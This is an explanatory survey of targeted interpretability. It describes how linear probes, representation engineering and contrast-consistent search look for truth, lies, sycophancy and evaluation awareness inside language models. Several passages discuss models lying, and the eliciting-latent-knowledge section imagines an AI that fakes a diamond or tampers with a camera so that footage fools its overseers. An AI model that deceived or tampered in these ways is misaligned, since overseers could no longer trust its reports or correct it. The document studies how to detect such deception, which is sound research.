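# Targeted interpretability: searching a language model for truthfulness, lies and stored facts

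## What targeted interpretability is and what it leaves out

Targeted interpretability starts with a specific question about a neural network and searches the network's internal activity for the answer. The question might be whether a language model represents what it has just written as true, or where it stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers also call this approach top-down or concept-based interpretability. It is part of a wider effort to understand what happens inside neural networks, whose developers design the training procedure but don't write the resulting program. Much of the best-known work in that effort, called mechanistic interpretability, instead breaks the network into parts and tries to explain its computation from the parts up.

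A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the right one, or it may represent the right one internally and output something else. A reader can't tell which from the transcript alone, because the output is the same in both cases.

### What happens inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block adds information to each token's vector from that token and earlier ones, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The MLP block, a small conventional network, then processes each token's vector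 separately.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that at any given token the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and rescaling those scores gives the probabilities for the next token.

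An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token. In the residual stream, this list may contain a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a researcher can pause the computation at many points and copy the stream's contents.

Interpreting the copy is harder. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect the 412th number in the list to mean anything by itself. The neurons inside the MLP blocks look like better candidates, and early researchers studied them one at a time, but single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from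 the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts. By that definition, neither a coordinate nor a neuron is a dependable place to look for a concept.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually look for a direction, which is a vector v such that activations lie further along v the more a concept is present. The dot product h·v (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) then reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation h to one score for the concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts this way, and most targeted interpretability methods rely on it.

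Targeted interpretability goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a fixed step separated male words from female ones. The pattern is less reliable than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

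The evidence Lee and colleagues collect contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture because the week returns from Sunday to Monday. Several models arrange the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak form, that only some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can reply that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. The hypothesis is thus a working assumption with a good record for some concepts. Even *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025),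 a survey friendly to the approach, acknowledges that many high-level features are only approximately linear.

Each targeted search relies on a new guess about how the network represents a concept, and that guess can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. They first looked for a direction that separated black stones from white ones, and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers when they looked for "my stone" against "your stone" instead. The activations represented the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the first search had used the wrong concept.

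A vector of a few thousand numbers has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a network can fit in far more if the angles only have to be close to right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a capacity that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. As *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains, packing directions this way causes interference, so a score for one concept picks up a little of others.

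### Two programmes

Targeted interpretability starts with a role and looks for the components of a model that perform it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with research that starts with components and looks for their roles.

Reverse-engineering starts with a network's neurons, weights and connections. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The researcher breaks the network into parts, guesses what each part does, and tests the guess. If this works, the result is the algorithm the network uses. A prominent example is a small transformer that had learned modular addition (adding on a clock face). It did the sums with a Fourier transform, converting numbers into waves, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards.

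A targeted search starts with a named concept, examples that have it and examples that lack it. It produces a location in the model and a direction, which anyone can use to compute a score on new text. A typical finding would be that one vector at the middle layers separates true statements from false ones with some measured accuracy.

That output doesn't show how the network arrived at the representation or whether later layers use it. It also misses any concept the researcher did not think to name. A researcher running a targeted search on the addition network, for example, probably wouldn't have thought to collect examples of Fourier components. Barez and colleagues add that a network's concepts need not correspond to any human category, and they think methods that discover concepts may be better for safety when the worry is an unknown failure.

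The boundary between the two is not clear. Sharkey and colleagues count both as branches of mechanistic interpretability, while Barez and colleagues count concept methods as mechanistic only if researchers have intervened on the concept and seen the model's behaviour change.

### Where the targeted approach came from

From about 2015, researchers in language processing trained small classifiers on the activations of larger networks to see whether the classifiers could recover properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers "probes" and gave a clear rationale for using them. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network's weights, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in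 a system.

In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked, but it can make that information easier to use. A probe measures this ease of use, not whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same kind of data as raw computer code, which contains all the information but would take too long to read for anyone to escape. They also gave a reason for caution by showing that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained digit-reading network, the random layers alone cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

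Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the categories their networks were already learning to predict. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users choose which concept to test. For example, a user can test an image classifier for stripes by collecting some striped pictures (30 could be enough) and some random ones, then fitting a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary is the direction for "striped". Kim and colleagues then computed how much the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny step in that direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

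Any set of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so the researchers repeated the fit, typically 500 times with new random images, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent. They found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. But when they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because chief executives wear suits. The direction also included things that usually accompany the concept, which has been a problem for the approach ever since.

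Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, developed these tools into a research programme for large language models. They studied processes such as lying and power-seeking as well as static concepts, and combined reading representations with controlling behaviour. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where much of the work took place, describes the basic method in a plain-language summary, also titled *Representation Engineering*. Researchers ask a model to answer a question truthfully, ask it to answer the same question with a lie, and compare the activations. The summary likens this to an MRI scan.

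Zou and colleagues also took their framing from neuroscience. In what Barack and Krakauer call the Sherringtonian view, cognition comes from connections between individual neurons in circuits. In the Hopfieldian view, it comes from patterns across whole populations of neurons, which researchers can study as spaces without tracing individual connections. Zou and colleagues assigned mechanistic interpretability to the first view and their own work to the second. They argued that the circuit view had explained simple mechanisms but stalled on complex ones, and that finding circuits took a lot of manual work. They added that people don't study psychology through neurotransmitters, even if psychology could in principle be derived from them. They also said that a purely circuit-based account is incompatible with the fact that networks often keep working after researchers delete entire layers.

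That last step goes too far, because a network with backup pathways would survive the same damage, and a circuit analysis could describe those pathways. The argument from levels is better, though it supports less than it may seem to. Andy Zou's talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* illustrates it with the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure and temperature without tracking individual particles. Physicists can trust that shortcut because statistical mechanics explains why it works and when it will stop working. Nobody has a comparable theory for an honesty direction in a language model, so researchers have to test each one experimentally before trusting it. Zou and colleagues wanted circuit research to continue alongside top-down work.

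### Reading, causing and changing

A direction can support three quite different claims, and many disputes in this literature come from sliding between them.

Researchers can read a concept from a model's activations by finding a direction that tracks it. The evidence is how accurately the direction predicts the concept, ideally on text unlike the examples used to find it. This evidence is purely correlational. The model may compute the concept elsewhere and never use it at that point, so changing the activations along the direction may not change the model's behavior. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it.

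Researchers have to interfere with the representation to show that it causes behaviour. Zou and colleagues list three kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers stimulate or suppress the activity and see whether the output changes. In the second, they remove the activity, as in lesion studies, and see whether performance drops, which tests whether the activity is necessary. In the third, they remove the concept completely, restore only the activity in question, and see whether performance recovers, which tests whether the activity is sufficient.

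Changing behaviour on purpose uses the same operations with a more demanding goal. The simplest method, steering, replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength of the push. Another deletes the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v.

A causal experiment succeeds if the output changes as expected, but a useful change must also hold on new inputs and leave other abilities intact. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for the altered one. Zou and colleagues found that directions good for reading were not always good for control, and concluded that a reading method deserves more trust if it also works for control.

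### Truth, honesty and lies

A model is truthful when its assertions match the world and honest when they match its beliefs. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the activations marks a claim as true, and researchers are partly trying to find out whether anything there deserves the name.

If a model outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the statement is true whatever the model believes. If another model has learned the common mistake and outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", its statement is false but honest. A third model lies if it represents Canberra as the capital but still outputs "Sydney".

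Neither fact-checking nor a probe that sorts true sentences from false ones can distinguish the second model from the third, because both produced the same false sentence. A lie detector needs some access to the mismatch between statement and belief. This distinction is easy to blur. In his talk, Zou says a model was lying when it made up an answer to the question of who was president in 2030. By his own definitions, the answer was a lie only if something in the activations marked it as false when the model produced it. If the model had no belief about who was president in 2030, its answer could not contradict one.

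## How a probe finds a chosen concept in a model's activations

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect true and false statements, run the model on each, copy the activations from one place in the network, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. Fitting the direction is easy, but it may not represent truth, because a classifier will use any difference that separates the groups, as with the pinstripes that ranked highest for "CEO".

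### Choosing the inputs and the place to look

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Using one template per dataset kept grammar and topic constant. They also stuck to simple facts that Meta's LLaMA-2 models had very likely learned, because a model that never learned where Hanoi is can't represent a claim about its location as true. A stricter design uses contrast pairs, two inputs that ideally differ only in the concept.

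To choose a layer and a token, Marks and Tegmark looked for activations that affected the model's answer. They prompted the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved the activations. They then reran the Chicago prompt many times, swapping in one saved activation each time, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Swaps noticeably changed the answer in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The end of the statement was the most likely place to find a judgement about the whole statement, so they chose the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether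 they were true or false.

A simpler method is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one, though some lie detectors combine several layers. Choosing the layer requires separate validation data, because choosing it by test score inflates the result. Zou and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter chat model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one set of training examples, their method scored 54.2% using the layer that did best on validation examples and 64.2% using the layer that did best on the test.

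The choice of token can matter as much. Zou and colleagues asked a smaller model which of two situations was happier, and added a misleading hint about the answer. The hint lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% when they read the activations at the prompt's last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token for "happiness". For text the model writes itself, researchers often average over many tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, averages over the whole reply except its last five tokens.

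### Fitting a direction

Each statement is now a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The simplest direction runs from the average false point to the average true one:

v = μ(true) − μ(false).

To score a new activation h, subtract the midpoint m between the two averages and take the dot product:

score = v·(h − m).

A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false".

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, the first tracking a statement's length and the second its truth. Two true statements lie at (2,3) and (4,3), and two false ones at (2,1) and (4,1). The true statements average (3,3) and the false ones (3,1), so the difference is v = (0,2). Length cancels out because each group has one short statement and one long one. The midpoint between the averages is (3,2), so both true statements score +2 and both false ones score −2.

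The usual alternative is logistic regression, which turns an activation into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is the direction and b shifts the threshold. Starting from labelled examples, with y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, a computer adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|².

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred statements, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups drawn at random. Researchers usually standardise the activations before training the probe, so that each dimension has the same spread.

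Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may not be the direction of the concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The second feature then adds noise to the truth score. Logistic regression cancels this noise by tilting w away from the truth direction, which improves classification. The difference of means, v, is unaffected because a feature that varies independently of truth has the same average in both groups. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark gain the benefit of the tilt by replacing v with Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix (a table of how the coordinates vary together within each group). They still use v as their estimate of the concept.

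Zou and colleagues fit their directions with a procedure they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). They put each statement into a template about the concept, such as "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following", then the statement, then "The amount of truthfulness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. For a process such as lying, they use paired prompts for honest and dishonest answers and record activations at every token of the reply.

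In the final step they pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and normalise the result to get a difference dᵢ. The LAT direction is the first principal component of these differences, meaning the unit vector u that maximises

Σ (u·(dᵢ − d̄))²,

where d̄ is the average difference. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Zou and colleagues found that it helped to shuffle the order within pairs, and the formula explains why. If every difference ran from false to true, truth would be part of the average d̄, and the formula subtracts the average. A principal component also has no preferred end, since u and −u fit equally well, so a few labelled examples have to settle which end means "true".

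The midpoint is only a default threshold. A monitor that checks millions of innocent conversations needs a stricter one, set on separate data to keep the false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases it flags) very low. Many papers instead report AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even when the AUROC is perfect, a threshold can fail on new prompts. If a new style of prompt raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold may flag everything.

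The last step is to test the probe on data unlike its training set. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean. The probes were more than 95% accurate in the two larger models, so they were probably not detecting something specific to numbers.

### When the concept travels with something else

If the researcher's true statements in the two-number model happen to be longer than the false ones, the true ones might lie at (4,3) and (6,3), and the false ones at (0,1) and (2,1). The averages are (5,3) and (1,1), so v = (4,2), which weights length twice as heavily as truth. The midpoint is still (3,2).

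| Statement | Position (length, truth) | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in training | (4,3) | +6 | true |
| True, in training | (6,3) | +14 | true |
| False, in training | (0,1) | −14 | false |
| False, in training | (2,1) | −6 | false |
| True and short, new | (1,3) | −6 | false |
| False and long, new | (5,1) | +6 | true |

The probe gets every training example right but both new ones wrong. Testing on held-out original data wouldn't reveal the problem, because true statements would be longer there too. Logistic regression doesn't help much either. Fitted to these four points without a penalty, it converges to the direction (1,1), which also labels the short true statement false.

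A confound like this may explain a perfect score in a recent study of lying. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) took 12 facts from each of three domains (geography, science and history) and had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answer honestly and then lie about each one. Nyoma trained a logistic regression probe on one domain and tested it on the others. AUROC was 1.000 for every combination of training and test domain. This looks like evidence that the probe found a general representation of deception.

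But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Changing from capitals to chemical symbols does not rule this out, because the template stays the same. The probe also scored at least 0.965 at every layer when transferred from geography to science. That would be unsurprising if it was detecting the form of the prompt, which is available from the earliest layers.

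Nyoma then ran a harder test that added a bluffing game as a second way of eliciting lies and used models from three families. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each one by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so the fiction-game template can't be the whole explanation. Prompt length might still be part of it. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones in the original fiction-game format, transfer between two of the families remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every pair of honest and lying examples backwards. The padding itself had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, so Nyoma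 leaves that case unresolved. In both games, the models were also told to deceive, and a probe could be detecting that instruction.

### Ruling out other explanations

The best way to stop a probe from detecting a correlated feature instead of the chosen concept is to train it on data that breaks the correlation. For example, true statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might be detecting probability. Negation reverses this pattern. LLaMA-2 rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when trained on both ordinary and negated statements. They also trained probes on likely and unlikely text with no factual content, and these did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability don't match.

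Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied the same idea to probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test. Researchers typically train these probes on benchmark questions and casual chat, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova used prompts with all four combinations of layout and purpose, matched the lengths of the main training sets, and probed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The standard probe flagged 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but it also flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests rewritten in benchmark format and none of the test items written as conversation. After training on all four combinations, the probe flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and every conversational test item. However, the examples used to evaluate it came from the same four sources as the training examples, so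 it could have learned to recognise the sources, which weakens this second result.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on bare statements did not transfer consistently to a prompt format with one added instruction, which asked whether the same kind of statement was correct.

Some researchers try to remove the confound afterwards. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning, taking the examples of each kind from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate. They then used regression to remove whatever the activations shared with the source benchmark, the number of answer options and response length, and accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but I don't think that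 follows.

Each kind of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the kind of reasoning. A linear probe's accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did represent deduction, so the data couldn't show whether it did.

A text-only baseline shows whether a classifier could do as well as the probe without the activations. The usual baseline is a simple classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are a text's word counts with extra weight for rare words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats both this baseline and a constant guess of the most common label. The margin over TF-IDF can be small. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe picked the right one of ten emotions 63.6% of the time, where chance is 10%.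 TF-IDF scored 54.6%, so the activations added nine percentage points. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, beat TF-IDF by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC in a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) predicts when a model's reasoning commits to deception. In its tests, predictions from word counts stayed near chance, while activations carried a useful signal. On Nyoma's fiction-game prompts, word counts would presumably give perfect predictions. That wouldn't prove that the probe detects only the wording, but there would be no evidence that it detects anything more.

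*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe finds answers in the activations or memorises them. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

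A control task of this kind would not have caught the problem in *Rift*. Random labels are hard to predict on new prompts and a template is easy to spot, so the probe would have looked highly selective. The control has to target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which intermediate reasoning states help a model answer when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed by reading position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat these controls.

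The problem that Alain and Bengio found with untrained networks can be severe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulate a random network about 100 units wide, from which a linear probe recovers two underlying variables as accurately as it does from a trained network. They suggest also predicting the activations from the variables, to see how much of the variation in the activations the variables explain. This was about 99% in a trained network and 20% in a random one. This second test is too strict for a concept like truth, though, because a language model represents thousands of things at once. Truth could explain a small fraction of the variation and still determine an answer.

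### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can pass all these checks and still read information that the model does not use. Researchers test for this with removal experiments, also called ablation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran one on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Because deleting any directions does some damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

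Their probe for broad parts of speech was 92% accurate. Deleting that information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion cut it only to 89.7%. Their probe for the start of a phrase was 85% accurate, against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. BERT didn't need phrase starts for this task, even though the probe could decode them. But when the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a small loss, but larger than the loss from random deletion.

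The deletion has to be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random deletion did more harm than the method Elazar and colleagues used, so any effect of that method is hard to interpret. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, avoided this problem.

Truth probes show a similar gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of a Gemma model into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using many features that are each rarely active. Of the 100 features most aligned with a truth-and-deception probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's True or False answer. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe was partly related to what drove the answer.

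Two probes with similar accuracy can also differ in their effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements, as researchers do in steering, and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. When trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the logistic regression probe scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

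Nyoma's deception direction failed this kind of test. Adding it to honest runs made the model produce incoherent text instead of a plausible false answer on all eight test facts. This looked like success at first because the correct answer disappeared. Subtracting the direction from lying runs did not restore the correct answer for any of the eight facts.

Changing a model's output by intervening on a direction doesn't prove what that direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also tested the difference between the mean activations for likely and unlikely text. This direction was poor at classifying statements as true or false, yet it scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true. They suspect this happened because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in that test set.

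## Finding what a model knows without labelled examples

Most of the probes described so far learned from statements that people had labelled true or false. This works for the capitals of countries but fails when a model represents things its overseers don't know, because nobody can write the labels.

### Why human labels can mislead a probe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. But the predictor can't get the footage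 right without modelling the tampering, so information about the tampering should be somewhere inside it.

An obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity. People would train it on simple scenes they fully understood and hope its answers stayed honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. They give the same answers on every scene people understand, but different answers when tampering fools the viewer. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits their labels better.

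A probe is a very simple reporter, so a truth probe trained on human labels might also learn what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument shows that this failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies this rule.

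The researchers first write out each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token, φ⁺ for the Yes version and φ⁻ for the No version. One of the two answers is correct, but the method uses no labels showing which.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average of all the Yes activations from each Yes activation, and do the same for No:

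φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻.

A linear probe then turns each result into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The answer score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, so the probe's answer is Yes.

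If a probe were trained only for consistency, it could reach zero loss by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss penalises this uninformative solution with a loss of min(0.5, 0.5)² = 0.25.

Neither loss determines which end of the direction means "true". Replacing each probability in the example with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, for an answer score of 0.15, or No. The total loss falls to 0.02, because the confidence loss measures only how close the smaller probability is to 0. A later, symmetric version gives both answers the same loss. Burns and colleagues tried both ends and reported whichever was more accurate on the test set. They also describe how the choice could, in principle, be made without labels.

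"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with equal numbers of each answer. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and answering questions about a passage, so "truth" here often meant the correct classification of a text. The averages exclude one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of the answers Yes. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the adjusted direct answers.

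A four-point gain over direct questioning doesn't show that CCS can find knowledge that a model's output hides. Burns and colleagues tested this more directly by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without making it imitate errors. CCS also avoided a drop in accuracy only when it used activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. With activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. None of the experiments involved a model that was lying.

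### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two losses can't pick out knowledge. A probe can minimise both by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's answers depend only on that property.

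A second proof starts from any existing probe. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, for any chosen set of questions, leaves the total symmetric loss unchanged. Every possible pattern of answers therefore has a probe with the same loss as the original.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it experimentally.

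The researchers tested CCS on film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, had predicted whether a review was positive with high accuracy without these words, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, when the words were added. PCA and clustering now separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts. Many CCS probes also separated them perfectly, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

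In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice and her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their output. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, mentioning her opinion once did not produce this pattern, but repeating it several times produced a similar one.

Farquhar and colleagues think better consistency rules won't solve the problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and any reasonably coherent set of beliefs will satisfy the rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect there to be many truth-like features, whereas Burns had suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own. The human simulator from the diamond example would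 be one of these features, since a person's beliefs about the footage are usually consistent too.

Their experiments support the claim about prominent features better than the claim about simulated beliefs. In the Alice test, as they acknowledge, the probe may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice used. A third test ruled this out by not stating her opinion. The prompt explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives wrong answers when a text is about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers for company texts, but PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answers. The effect did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and a later team failed to reproduce it in three other models.

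### Contrast pairs and cluster normalisation

CCS may owe most of its accuracy to the paired statements, and the logic that motivated it seems to add little beyond that. In the original experiments, PCA on the differences between paired activations scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS, without using either loss. Scott Emmons made this comparison in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues cited it later that year and also found that CCS and PCA agreed on more individual answers than their accuracies would predict.

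"Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel out its effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that it doesn't because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana".

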